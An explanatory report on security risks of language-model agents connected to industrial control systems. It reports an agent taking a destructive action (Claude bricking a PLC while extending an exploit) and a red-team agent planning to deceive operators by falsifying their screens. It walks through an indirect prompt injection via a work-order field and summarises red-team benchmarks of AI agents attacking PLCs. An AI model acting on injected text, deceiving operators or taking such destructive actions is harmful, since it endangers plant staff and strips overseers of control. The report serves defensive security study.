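# Security risks of LLM-driven multi-agent systems in industrial control and the industrial Internet of Things

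## Industrial control networks and the language-model agents connected to them

Power stations, waterworks and factories rely on industrial control systems (ICS), which consist of the controllers, sensors, actuators, operator screens and networks that keep a physical process running. ICS are a type of operational technology (OT), which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. OT also includes building automation and transport systems. Unlike in office IT, a wrong value in OT can have a direct physical effect, such as opening a valve.

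In the last few years, engineers have begun to connect large language models (LLMs) to this equipment. A language model by itself only produces text, but software can turn that text into commands, which lets the model act as an agent. Several agents that exchange messages to finish a shared task form a multi-agent system. An attacker may feed the agents false readings or orders, slow them down enough to disrupt the industrial process, or read their messages to learn how the plant works. An agent may also fail without being attacked. The damage depends on how the plant's network is laid out and where the agents connect to it.

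### A reading's way through the plant

A heated tank in a chemical plant might have a sensor that turns temperature into an electrical signal. A cable carries the signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs a fixed program. Many times a second, day and night, the program reads the inputs, computes, and sets the outputs without anyone watching. If the tank is at 78 °C and the target is 80 °C, the program opens the steam valve a little further.

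A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects the reading from the PLC, displays it on an operator's screen and raises an alarm if it passes a limit. The operator can send a new target back through the SCADA system to the PLC. Higher in the network, a database called a historian stores the reading with millions of others, and production software matches it to a batch. A summary eventually reaches the business network, where staff use it to calculate the cost of steam.

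Engineers commonly sort these stations into the levels of the Purdue Model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, use a version of it in their guidance on AI in OT. Their version puts sensors and actuators at level 0, PLCs at level 1, SCADA and operator screens at level 2, site-wide systems such as the historian at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. The agencies place small predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from lower levels. An agent that commands a machine does not fit this scheme very well, because it may run on a level 4 server or in a cloud and still act on level 1.

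The reading changes form in transit because different parts of a plant use different protocols. Modbus, which dates from 1979, is the simplest of the common ones. The SCADA server requests the content of a numbered register from the PLC and receives a number, such as 784. The engineers' documentation, rather than the message, specifies that 784 means 78.4 °C in the third tank. OPC UA, a newer standard, presents the same reading as a variable with a name and a data type. An OPC UA server can also offer functions, called methods, that a client elsewhere on the network can call to start a pump or load a workpiece.

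With MQTT, devices publish messages to a topic on a central broker, which sends a copy to every subscriber, so the sender does not need to know who is listening. This suits the industrial Internet of Things (IIoT), the growing number of networked sensors, machines and small edge computers that share data beyond a single control loop. For example, a vibration sensor on the tank's pump may publish directly to a cloud maintenance service, bypassing the PLC and the SCADA server. Most modern plants have connections like this that skip levels of the control hierarchy.

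### Security and safety

Information security concerns three properties, which the heated tank can illustrate. Availability means that data and systems are there when someone needs them. If the SCADA server freezes, the operator can neither see an alarm nor change the target. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or systems without authority. If an intruder changes the tank's temperature reading from 85 °C to 70 °C, the PLC follows its program and adds steam. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can see it. A batch's temperature curve, for example, may reveal much of the recipe to a competitor. Offices tend to worry most about confidentiality. In OT, availability typically has the highest priority, according to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), course notes on NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

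Functional safety is separate from security and concerns physical harm to people or property, whatever the cause. Plants often give it separate equipment, such as a switch on the tank that shuts off the steam above 95 °C regardless of the PLC's commands. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the word "safety" on its own only in this sense. An authorised engineer who types in the wrong limit makes the tank unsafe without any breach of security, while an attacker who keeps triggering the shut-off loses the plant a night's production but hurts nobody.

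### From text to a machine command

An LLM agent is a language model inside a loop. On each turn, software assembles a context from standing instructions, the goal, recent messages and current plant data. The model then produces either a plain answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software executes the function and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) puts a digital twin, a software counterpart of the equipment, between the agent and the plant. The twin supplies the agent with the plant's current state and the functions it may call.

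In a small laboratory setup described in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) connected language models to a Siemens S7-1500 PLC over OPC UA. They gave the models only three tools: read a variable, write a variable, and adjust a variable by an amount or a percentage. The third tool does the arithmetic so that the model never has to. The PLC held four parameters (motor speed, temperature and two text fields), and the researchers gave the same fifty commands to five models. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out 96% to 98% of the commands correctly, and two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, carried out 90%.

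In total, 15 of the 250 attempts failed, most of them through mundane errors. The most common was dropping a minus sign, as when GPT-5 was told to reduce the motor speed by 10 and raised it by 10 instead. The open-weight model Qwen3:32B once made the same call twice, adding 40 to the speed when the operator had asked for 20. These were well-formed requests for a permitted change to a permitted variable, and the PLC's values changed accordingly. Models have improved since 2025 and would probably make fewer mistakes on such simple commands, but the interface still passes on a reversed command in the same way as a correct one. Hofmann and colleagues later fitted a spray-coating machine with the same interface, so that an operator could start a coating run by voice and ask for a higher speed.

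Some of the models in this experiment reached their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server publishes a list of functions, each with a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, and any compatible model can call them. Without a shared standard, engineers have to write a separate connection for each pairing of model and machine. MCP also fills a gap in older protocols. *Agentic IoT* (Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök, 2026) observes that MQTT and similar protocols carry readings and commands efficiently but cannot express goals, capabilities or negotiation.

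Agents are slow compared with a control loop. In the architecture that Sevinç and colleagues propose, an agent on a device completes a turn within milliseconds, one on an edge computer takes seconds, and one that plans for the whole system from the cloud may take minutes or hours. Agents that use a large language model belong in the slower groups. In practice, the PLC keeps a tank at 80 °C, and the agent assesses whether 80 °C is the right target.

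### Six modules around a conveyor

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated factory that combines all of these pieces. The factory was built at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich and is modelled on a real demonstration line. Its product is a plate with up to five wooden blocks on it. A hexagonal conveyor carries the plates past six modules, one on each side: a plate dispenser, two assembly stations (only one of which can rotate parts), a quality inspection, a recycling station that removes the blocks from faulty products, and a handover point for a delivery vehicle.

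Each module has an OPC UA server whose methods correspond to the module's skills, such as inserting a block. The conveyor's only method moves a plate one step. An MCP server wraps each module's methods as tools. The agent receives a name, a description and a schema for each tool, while only the MCP server holds the OPC UA address and the exact form of each method. An engineer can therefore replace a module and update one MCP server without changing the agents. The agents exchange messages over MQTT.

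One helper program, a state tracker, keeps a snapshot of the factory (where each plate is, which blocks remain, what the inspection found) and puts it at the top of the model's input on every turn. Another removes tools that make no physical sense at the moment, so no agent can request an inspection before the plate is inside the inspection module.

Köhle and colleagues compared three ways of arranging the agents. In the monolithic arrangement, one agent has all the tools for every module. It never has to wait for messages from other agents, but everything that happens in the factory is added to its single, growing context.

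In the orchestrator arrangement, a central agent runs the conveyor and directs six specialist agents, one per module. It delegates a job by publishing a message on the specialist's command topic. The specialist then runs its own loop of tool calls and publishes a plain-text reply on a separate topic. This arrangement keeps the overview in one place, but Köhle and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes the central agent a single point of failure.

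The peer-to-peer arrangement has no central agent. Each module agent does its own step, moves the plate to the next side of the hexagon and sends a message to the agent there. An agent may message only certain others, and the pattern of who can message whom is the group's topology. A peer's message enters the receiving model's context where a user's instructions would normally go, labelled with the sender's name.

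In each arrangement, the agents attempted nine production challenges ten times each, using the open-weight model Gemma4:31B on a local workstation. The percentages below are solve rates, the share of runs in which the agents delivered the order.

| Challenge | One agent | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: single orders, including one with an empty magazine and one with a defective block | 100% | 100% | 100% |
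| 6: two orders at the same time | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 7: every block in the first assembly station is defective | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| 8: the first assembly station reports success but places no blocks | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 9: a stretch of conveyor reports success but the plate stays put | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Mean | 93% | 87% | 93% |

The mean success rates are a poor guide to which arrangement is better. Each is based on ninety runs, so the gap between 93% and 87% is only six runs, and the orchestrator failed eight on challenge 7 alone. On ordinary orders, the choice of arrangement has little effect on success but does affect speed. The single agent averaged 163 seconds per challenge, the orchestrator 279 and the peers 353, partly because messages take time and partly because the peers' models competed for the same graphics processor. The peers used the fewest tokens (the word fragments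 that models read and write) because each works from a narrow local context.

Challenges 8 and 9 contain silent faults, in which a machine reports success but nothing has happened. A conventional control program continues as if the report were true unless an engineer foresaw the fault and wrote a check for it. Köhle and colleagues argue that nobody can list such faults in advance and that agents are valuable because they can reason from the mismatch between the expected and actual state of the factory. This is slightly overstated, since many plants have a position sensor at the end of the belt that would catch a stuck plate. But the agents did find faults that nobody had written logic to handle. When the assembly station placed no blocks, they had to trace the failed inspection back to it and move the work to the other station. The single agent and the peers did so in every run.

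The arrangements differed more in the test with the stuck conveyor. The orchestrator sent the plate around the other way in all ten runs. It could see the whole transport network and had little else to handle. The single agent had to handle routing, assembly, inspection and delivery in one loop, and it often retried the same move until time ran out. The peer agents had to pass news of the fault from one to another, and none of them could replan the whole route. One of these two arrangements succeeded in four of ten runs and the other in five, a difference too small to show which weakness is worse.

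An agent can detect a silent fault only if other information contradicts the machine's report. In this experiment, the state snapshot supplied much of that information. Without it, the single agent's mean solve rate fell from 93% to 88%, and its solve rate on the conveyor fault fell from 40% to 20%. Each challenge was run only ten times, so the drop on the conveyor fault amounts to two runs and the size of the effect is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that, without the snapshot, the agent cannot tell a broken belt from its own mistake in working out where the plate is.

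The failure that wasted the most tokens and time, in challenge 7, involved no false report. The inspection correctly rejected one product after another because every block in the first assembly station was defective. The second station had good blocks of the same types, but in the failing runs the orchestrator went back and forth between assembly and inspection and never switched stations. These runs used about 2 million tokens and 1,050 seconds on average before they timed out, while the same order with good blocks took 44,000 tokens and 70 seconds. Even at cloud prices the wasted tokens would have cost only about 26 cents, but a production line that spends seventeen minutes on a one-minute job has effectively stopped. The two runs that succeeded still needed between 258 and 292 tool calls, while an agent that knew about the defect would have needed only 18.

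The 93% figure applies to a cooperative network with accurate state information. The experiment tested bad parts and broken machines, but no attacker and no realistic network delay. The MQTT broker was local, and the researchers ran the model on their own workstation because the varying load of a data centre would have disturbed the timings. They used a single model and a single layout, whose central belt puts the peers at a disadvantage. They expect a physical line to add sensor noise and communication delay.

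### How far deployment has gone

Most published work on such systems has not gone beyond simulations and test benches. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (Moghaddam, Santilli et al., 2026) provides the broadest count, classifying 45 studies from a search of the literature up to March 2026. Of these, 29 evaluated their system on physical hardware, 12 only in simulation or on datasets, and 2 not at all. The remaining 2 used production data, but not from a plant. One of these systems repairs reports in Microsoft's business software Power BI, and the other schedules language models in cloud data centres.

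The figure of 29 makes the work look more advanced than it is. The hardware in the papers is largely the computers that run the models, such as small Jetson and Raspberry Pi boards, smartphones and data-centre graphics processors, rather than industrial equipment such as machine tools. Moghaddam and colleagues assign seven studies to industry and enterprise automation, but these include the Power BI system, one that inspects roadside guardrails and one that fine-tunes personal language models on nearby devices. The other four concern manufacturing or industrial IoT proper, two using hardware and two using simulation. The mapping also found that tests against an adversary are rare and that most designs assume better connectivity than their intended settings can offer. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers manufacturing, similarly concludes that industrial applications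 remain at an early stage and often follow predefined workflows. One limit Xia lists for the Stuttgart prototypes is that they still need human intervention in safety-critical conditions.

Vendors' announcements suggest a faster pace, but it matters what each agent is allowed to access. Köhle and colleagues distinguish agents that write production programs offline from agents that operate live machines. The product with the widest reach, Siemens' Eigen Engineering Agent, is an offline agent that writes PLC code, lays out operator screens and configures devices. Siemens says more than 100 companies in 19 countries piloted it, and since April 2026 it has been available to the more than 600,000 users of the company's engineering software. The agent finishes its work before production starts, but the code it wrote then runs on the controller.

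In July 2026 Emerson (2026) introduced five agents for Ovation, its control system for power and water utilities, for tasks such as interpreting alarms and finding root causes. The agents analyse plant conditions in the background and recommend changes, and Emerson says operators always retain command. Plants can deploy them from autumn 2026, according to USA Automation (2026), and Emerson plans 28 more. Further agent features followed on 1 December. Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026) reports that these are for process simulation and refinery planning. They do not control live processes.

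Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise said in October 2026 that they were developing agents to run close to the plant. The agents would "recommend or initiate corrective actions", according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. Initiating an action goes beyond advising one, though the companies also promise to keep personnel in control of critical decisions. The agents are still in development. The announcement presents the Chilean pulp and paper producer CMPC as an existing user, but CMPC has spent three years using the monitoring system on which the agents could build, not the agents.

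Siemens (2026) claims real-world deployments for Intelligence Center X, software from June 2026 that coordinates agents and people across a company's data and workflows. It describes the processes as human-in-the-loop. In May 2025, the company had already announced that its industrial agents would work with agents from other makers and that it was planning a marketplace for both. None of these vendors describes a group of language-model agents that runs live equipment without an operator's approval. They would have a commercial reason to mention such a system if it existed, so the lack of any mention is fair evidence that such systems are at least uncommon.

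Trend's *Honeywell* gives figures from that company's 2026 survey, in which 23% of respondents reported autonomous or agentic operation for threat detection. This figure covers security tools that watch an OT network for intruders. It does not count agents that control a process, and tools described as "autonomous" may not use a language model.

Connectors are also becoming available separately from finished agents. Inductive Automation (2025), which makes the SCADA platform Ignition, previewed an MCP module for it in September 2025. An early-access version was out by February 2026, according to a post by paul-griffith (2026) in the company's forum thread *Anyone testing ChatGPT ability to rewrite JSON to create content?*. That spring, testers in another thread there, *MCP Module Early Access*, were still struggling to connect the module to Anthropic's Claude. Independent developers have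 built their own connectors. One of these, listed in Socket's *ignition-mcp* with only 184 downloads a week, lets an AI assistant browse an Ignition system's alarms and history and write to its tags. Tags are the named variables behind the operator's screen, and on the heated tank one of them would be the target temperature.

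## What conventional SCADA security assumes and where agents break it

Engineers were protecting industrial plants long before anyone connected a language model to one, and they had settled on a few methods. They learn how a network normally behaves and look for departures from it. They divide the plant into compartments and restrict the traffic between them. They check who is sending a command. They also count, often without saying so, on the fact that few intruders know enough about a process to damage it. Four assumptions lie behind these methods:

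1. Control logic is fixed, so abnormal behaviour stands out.
2. Compartments in the network keep untrusted traffic away from controllers.
3. A command from an authenticated source reflects an authorised intention.
4. Turning access into physical damage takes rare knowledge of the process.

Agents affect these assumptions in two ways. An attacker may use their own agent to explore the network and write code for the break-in, or may take over an agent that the plant's owner installed, for instance by hiding instructions in text the agent reads (indirect prompt injection). Most experiments in this section concern attackers' own agents, but they also help estimate what an attacker could gain by hijacking a plant's agent.

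### Stuxnet, an attack from before AI

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran even though the site had an air gap, meaning no network connected its control system to the outside world. Booz Allen's *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* recounts that Stuxnet crossed the gap on a USB drive, installed itself on the PLCs that controlled the centrifuges, and caused physical destruction while feeding the operators false sensor data.

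Three of the four assumptions failed at Natanz. Stuxnet changed the control logic, but the change did not stand out because Stuxnet also tampered with the engineering software that would have displayed it. Someone carried the malware across an air gap, which is about as strict as compartments get. The motor drives received the harmful commands from the plant's own PLCs, their usual source of commands.

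The assumption that attackers need process knowledge held for Stuxnet. The malware acted only where it found a particular arrangement of motor drives, so its makers must have known what equipment Natanz used and which speeds would harm a centrifuge. Analysts generally attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, and few other attackers could have gathered that knowledge. If AI makes such knowledge easy to gather, many more people could carry out attacks of this kind.

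### Spotting abnormal behaviour

Activity on a conventional control network is repetitive. The SCADA server in the heated-tank example reads the same PLC registers at the same interval all day, and the PLC's program changes only when an engineer loads a new version. Monitoring software can learn this pattern and raise an alarm when an unfamiliar computer appears, or when a familiar one starts writing to registers it previously only read.

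An LLM agent chooses each tool call as it works, so the same job can produce very different traffic. In Köhle and colleagues' test with defective blocks, even the orchestrator's successful runs took more than ten times as many tool calls as the order required. A monitor trained on smooth production would probably have raised an alarm, even though there was no attacker. If engineers widen the limits to allow for such runs, they also make an intruder harder to detect. This trade-off is hard to avoid because plants install agents partly to do things nobody programmed.

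Change detection has a similar problem. Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that an unexpected change to a configuration, a process variable or a privilege level can reveal a compromised system, even when the change comes from an authenticated account. This works well in a plant where a few engineers change the tank's target twice a month. If an agent's job is to adjust the target every hour, someone first has to define which adjustments are unexpected.

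Much of the system below the agent stays fixed. The PLC still runs one program, and engineers can still compare it with the approved copy. Agents that write PLC code, like the one from Siemens, may make new versions more frequent, but engineers can still keep an approved copy of each. The physics also stays the same. If the tank normally takes twenty minutes to warm by 10 °C, a reading that jumps by 10 °C in a second is suspect no matter who set the target. An agent with three tools can make only three kinds of request, and a monitor can check the values in those requests even if it cannot predict when they will come.

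Attackers' agents can blend into normal traffic. In the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton's laboratory tests, agents became harder to detect when they used the equipment's own protocols and connections that the network already trusted, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). In a joint advisory, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that attackers outside the laboratory are studying American installations of Siemens S7 PLCs with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. So far, this activity has been mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

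### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, provides a method for dividing a system into compartments. Engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones, which communicate through conduits. The rules for each conduit list what may pass. In the heated-tank plant, the PLC and its sensors might form one zone, and the SCADA server and operator screens another. The conduit between them might accept Modbus requests from the SCADA server and drop everything else. A virus on an office laptop would then have no direct route to the steam valve.

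Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, which develops the standards with the IEC, argues that this method already handles embedded AI (AI features inside industrial products). He tells Food Engineering that a plant that follows the standards "should have little risk from embedded AI" because zones and conduits block all communication that nobody has explicitly allowed, so an AI feature cannot communicate outside its zone without permission. Lee Coffey, also of Rockwell Automation, similarly regards AI as one of many technologies that enlarge the attack surface, and sees no fundamental change in how to manage security.

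Reynolds is right that a strict conduit would stop an AI assistant, added to a SCADA product in an update, from sending plant data to its maker's cloud. Nobody has to understand the model to write that rule. But many organisations do not meet his condition. The same article cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. These breaches occurred at the enterprise level, and industrial networks may be stricter.

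Even in a plant that follows the standards perfectly, an attacker can influence an agent through the text it needs to read for its work. Suppose an agent in the SCADA zone plans maintenance and reads work orders from the business network through a conduit. An attacker who controls a contractor's account files a work order with instructions for the model in the description field. The firewall checks the sender, destination and protocol, and all three are correct. It may also confirm that the work order has the right format, but it cannot determine that one sentence will lead the model to raise the tank's target temperature.

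The agent then sends the new target to the PLC through a second conduit, where it also has write permission. Both messages comply with the rules. The harm arises because the model uses the first message to produce the second, and a conduit's rules do not cover how a model uses what it reads.

Attackers also used permitted paths before AI. Even an air-gapped site has to bring in files, and Stuxnet travelled that way. But Stuxnet depended on flaws in ordinary software, which a manufacturer can patch. A language model that reads text and acts on it is working as designed, so there is no single flaw to patch.

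Zoning still limits what the attacker gains. It keeps outsiders from addressing the PLC directly, and a hijacked agent can reach only the equipment its conduits lead to. The agent also cannot send a recipe to an arbitrary address on the internet. If the switch that shuts off the steam above 95 °C is in a separate zone with no conduit from the agent, it still works, so the attacker can spoil a batch but cannot heat the tank past the limit. An agent that only writes reports needs no conduit back to the PLC, and without one, hostile text in its input cannot become a direct command.

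This protection is weaker when many connections meet at one machine. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that in one test, an attacker's agent found a SCADA gateway with live, authenticated sessions to fourteen OT devices. These included every PLC the agent had identified, in both of the plant's process cells. Whoever controlled the gateway could reach all fourteen devices. A single agent with tools for every module has much the same kind of access. A peer-to-peer design fits a zoned network better because it spreads this access over several agents.

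### Authenticated commands

Authentication in OT is patchy. Traditional Modbus has none, so a PLC that uses it accepts commands from any computer that can reach the PLC. OPC UA can require certificates and signatures, but a plant has to turn them on. Attackers studying Siemens S7 PLCs use open-source automation libraries to read and write the controllers' memory, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

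Authentication, where it exists, establishes which account sent a command. Security staff tend to assume that the account's owner meant to send it unless someone has stolen the password, which is usually a reasonable assumption for a human operator.

An agent with a legitimate account can send commands that its operator did not intend, even if nobody has stolen its credentials. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiment, the reversed motor command reached the PLC as a valid request from an authorised client. The message would have looked exactly the same if a hostile sentence in a maintenance note had caused the reversal.

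A "confused deputy" is a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. In conventional software, a programmer can usually find the missing check that allowed the trick and add it, but a language model has no separate line of code for each instruction it should refuse.

In an orchestrator arrangement, a supervisor's request passes through the central agent, a specialist agent and an MCP server before it reaches the machine. If the MCP server uses its own credentials, the machine can verify that the call came from the MCP server, but not what the supervisor asked for. The machine's log won't show the original request either, so an investigator can't check the command against it unless the plant also recorded the messages between the agents.

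The security company Forescout considers mistakes by authorised agents a more immediate danger than an agent attacking a controller unprompted. It reached this view after running an experiment in which an AI system damaged a controller while following instructions.

Authentication is still useful for its original purpose of keeping strangers out. If each agent has its own account, a plant can also shut out one misbehaving agent, whereas with a shared account it would have to stop them all.

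### How much process knowledge an attacker still needs

Write access to a PLC does not by itself lead to damage. An intruder who finds the number 784 in a register does not know that it is a temperature. If the intruder changes the number, the PLC may overwrite it a fraction of a second later. If the intruder finds and opens the steam valve, the temperature rises until the switch shuts off the steam at 95 °C.

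Conventional SCADA security assumes that few attackers know enough to cause damage that they choose in advance and can sustain against the plant's own controls. Crude disruption takes less knowledge. Over about six months in 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. According to Help Net Security, nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI.

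#### PLCBench: from a network connection to a physical effect

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an attacker's agent can achieve such an effect. It used four real PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, each connected to a computer that simulated a physical process. The simulation sent sensor values to the PLC, the PLC ran its control program, and its outputs changed the simulation. The four processes were a single tank, a heater, a vessel for mixing and evaporation, and a system of four linked tanks.

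The agent started with a network connection to the PLC, the PLC's address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping the temperature above 130 °C. It had to work out which protocol the PLC used, which variables controlled the process and what to write to them. It had readings from the process and public software libraries for industrial protocols, and was limited to one hour and 100 actions. Five models each attempted all 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, for 240 runs in total.

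A program with fixed rules scored each run from recorded network traffic and the simulation's record of the process, rather than from the agents' own accounts of their success.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| Wrote any data to it | 141 |
| Wrote to a variable that the process uses | 137 |
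| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Achieved the complete goal for 30 seconds | 75 |

Most failures occurred when the agent tried to identify the right service or read from it. In 98 runs the agent never read any data, all but two of them on the Beckhoff or Mitsubishi PLC. On the Beckhoff, the agents recognised the service every time but read from it in only 12 of 60 runs. On the Mitsubishi, they found the right service in only 12 of 60 runs. They had almost no trouble with the Siemens and Schneider controllers.

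In another 62 runs, the agent wrote to a relevant variable but could not bring the process to its target state and keep it there. The agent had to keep the heater above 130 °C without exceeding 135 °C, where a protective trip forced cooling. The linked tanks were harder still, because the agent had to keep one more than 85% full and another between 45% and 60%, and a change to one affected the other. It succeeded in 11 of the 33 runs in which it wrote to a relevant variable, compared with 25 of 34 for the single tank.

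The overall success rate was 31%, but it varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 achieved the goal in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), and at least once for every combination of PLC and process. It wrote to a relevant variable in 40 runs and failed in only two of those. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 15 times, Kimi K2.7 nine times, Sonnet 5 eight times and DeepSeek V4 Pro five times. Zhou and colleagues counted a model's refusal to take part as a failure, so a low score does not necessarily mean a lack of skill. An attacker would choose the best model that complies, so GPT-5.5's result is more informative than the average.

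Success in this benchmark means that a simulated level or temperature stayed beyond a limit for thirty seconds, which falls well short of what Stuxnet did. Nothing broke, the simulations were simplified, and no operator was there to notice and intervene. The agents also did not have to break into the network first.

But stronger models have appeared since. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested some of them on a hardened simulated office network with no industrial equipment. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

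AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Even so, their ability to figure out unfamiliar systems suggests that PLCBench understates what the best current models could do, especially with the two PLCs on which most of the agents failed.

#### The Booz Allen tests: from the perimeter to the control zone

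Booz Allen's study, published on 6 October 2026, covers the part of an attack that PLCBench leaves out. The company used an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that stood in for a factory, with hundreds of devices in corporate, intermediate and production zones. The devices included real PLCs, a SCADA platform, a motor and a robotic arm. The operators told the AI models which parts of the network were in scope and gave them general directions, but no source code, technical documents or guidance on OT. InfoCom reports that Booz Allen used two advanced models from leading providers and declined to name them.

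The models met the objectives in all eight scenarios. In one run, according to Help Net Security, a model took just over 16 minutes after breaking through the perimeter to reach the control zone and start acting there. In another, within minutes, an agent found the robotic arm's programming interface, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protected zones and limits of movement, and moved it.

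The agents also recovered from mistakes. One tried to change what operators saw on their screens but altered a version of the interface that was not in use. When nothing happened, it examined the active connections, found the version the control room was running and took over the display. The same agent found the gateway with fourteen open sessions and observed that it could send commands to the PLCs and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. Stuxnet did both at Natanz. Booz Allen's agent only identified the possibility, and Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* rightly points out that the agent did not deceive a real operator with false measurements.

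Conventional defences such as firewalls, segmentation and endpoint protection delayed or blocked some of the models' actions, but the models often found another way. One PLC at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start. According to Help Net Security, the models relied mostly on the devices' own protocols and on default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. The main change was speed, because one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

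These results are weaker evidence than PLCBench's about what agents can do alone. A person approved every exploit and every action with a physical effect, and may have stopped some bad ideas. Booz Allen, which sells security services, chose the objectives, and nobody outside the company has replicated the tests. The study calls its results preliminary. The robotic arm result is also limited evidence of process knowledge, because moving an arm once is much easier than holding a process in a dangerous state. PLCBench tests that harder task but starts with access to the PLC, so neither study demonstrates the whole path from outside the plant to sustained damage.

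#### Forescout's broken controller

In September 2026, Forescout reported on an attack that requires much deeper technical knowledge. Its researchers had an exploit that ran their own code on one model of WAGO PLC, and they wanted to adapt it to a similar model with help from Anthropic's Claude. They had neither the device's source code nor a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs.

The adaptation worked, but only with a lot of human help. Researchers had to steer Claude away from dead ends and supply missing context. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model usage. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. But after Claude had solved the hardest problem, it produced two working variants in only 12 minutes.

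The researchers then asked Claude to extend the exploit to control the PLC remotely. One attempt failed when it wrote to the PLC's permanent memory and disabled the device for good. Losing a PLC would still be a serious incident for a plant, and an attacker who only wants to stop production may not mind that outcome. Such an attacker can do physical damage by accident, without knowing anything about the process.

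Forescout's experiment involved one exploit on one target and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are no longer the strongest models. It therefore supports only the conclusion that, with those models, this kind of attack still needed an expert.

#### Planning and real intrusions

Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems and asked them for attack plans. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The rate was 5.2% for the best American open-weight model and 36.2% for the best open-weight model from elsewhere. Some plans omitted vital steps or assumed access that the attacker would not have had. PLCBench exposes gaps of this kind by requiring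 the agent to act.

In the best-documented real case, which the industrial security firm Dragos reported in May 2026, an intruder used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface at a water utility as a possible route to OT, but there was no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems, according to Help Net Security. AI can also speed up defensive work. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant much faster than they otherwise could have.

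Process knowledge is therefore less of a barrier than it was in 2010, but how much less depends on the plant. A good model can now work out a common protocol and push a simple process past a limit. Linked processes and independent safety equipment remain much harder to overcome.

### What attackers' agents reveal about a plant's own agents

In all these experiments, the agent worked for the attacker from the start. The results are still relevant to hijacking a plant's own agent, because that agent already has much of the access and information that an attacker's agent has to find. In PLCBench, 98 of the 165 unsuccessful runs ended before the agent had read anything from the PLC. A plant's own agent does not face this obstacle, because engineers have already connected it to the equipment and described its tools.

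In the PLCBench runs where the agent wrote to a relevant variable, it achieved its goal 55% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also compared agents with poorer and richer views of the process, and found that the success rate after such a write was 44.2% with the poorer view and 64.0% with the richer one. A plant's agent usually needs a rich view to do its job, but the same snapshot of the factory that helps it notice a stuck conveyor would also help it carry out a hijacker's instructions.

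The PLCBench agents could write to any variable they found and received the harmful goal as their main task, so these percentages don't measure how likely a hijacking is to succeed. A plant's agent has only the tools that its engineers provide. A hijacker also has to introduce the harmful goal through a document or a message that conflicts with the agent's standing instructions, and the model may not act on it. But a hijacker may not need to enter the control network, since permission to file a work order could be enough.

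An attacker can also combine the two approaches. Booz Allen's agents used existing connections, and the gateway was valuable because so many devices trusted it. An attacker's agent inside a plant would have the same reason to look for the plant's own agents and message them.

Forescout's broken PLC illustrates a risk that exists even without an attacker. Claude disabled the device while doing what the researchers had asked. A maintenance agent with equally broad access to a controller could make the same kind of mistake during routine work.

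| Assumption | What carries over | What weakens | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control logic is fixed | Checks on the PLC's program, on permitted values and on physical plausibility | Alarms that depend on regular traffic | Legitimate commands in an order that nobody can predict |
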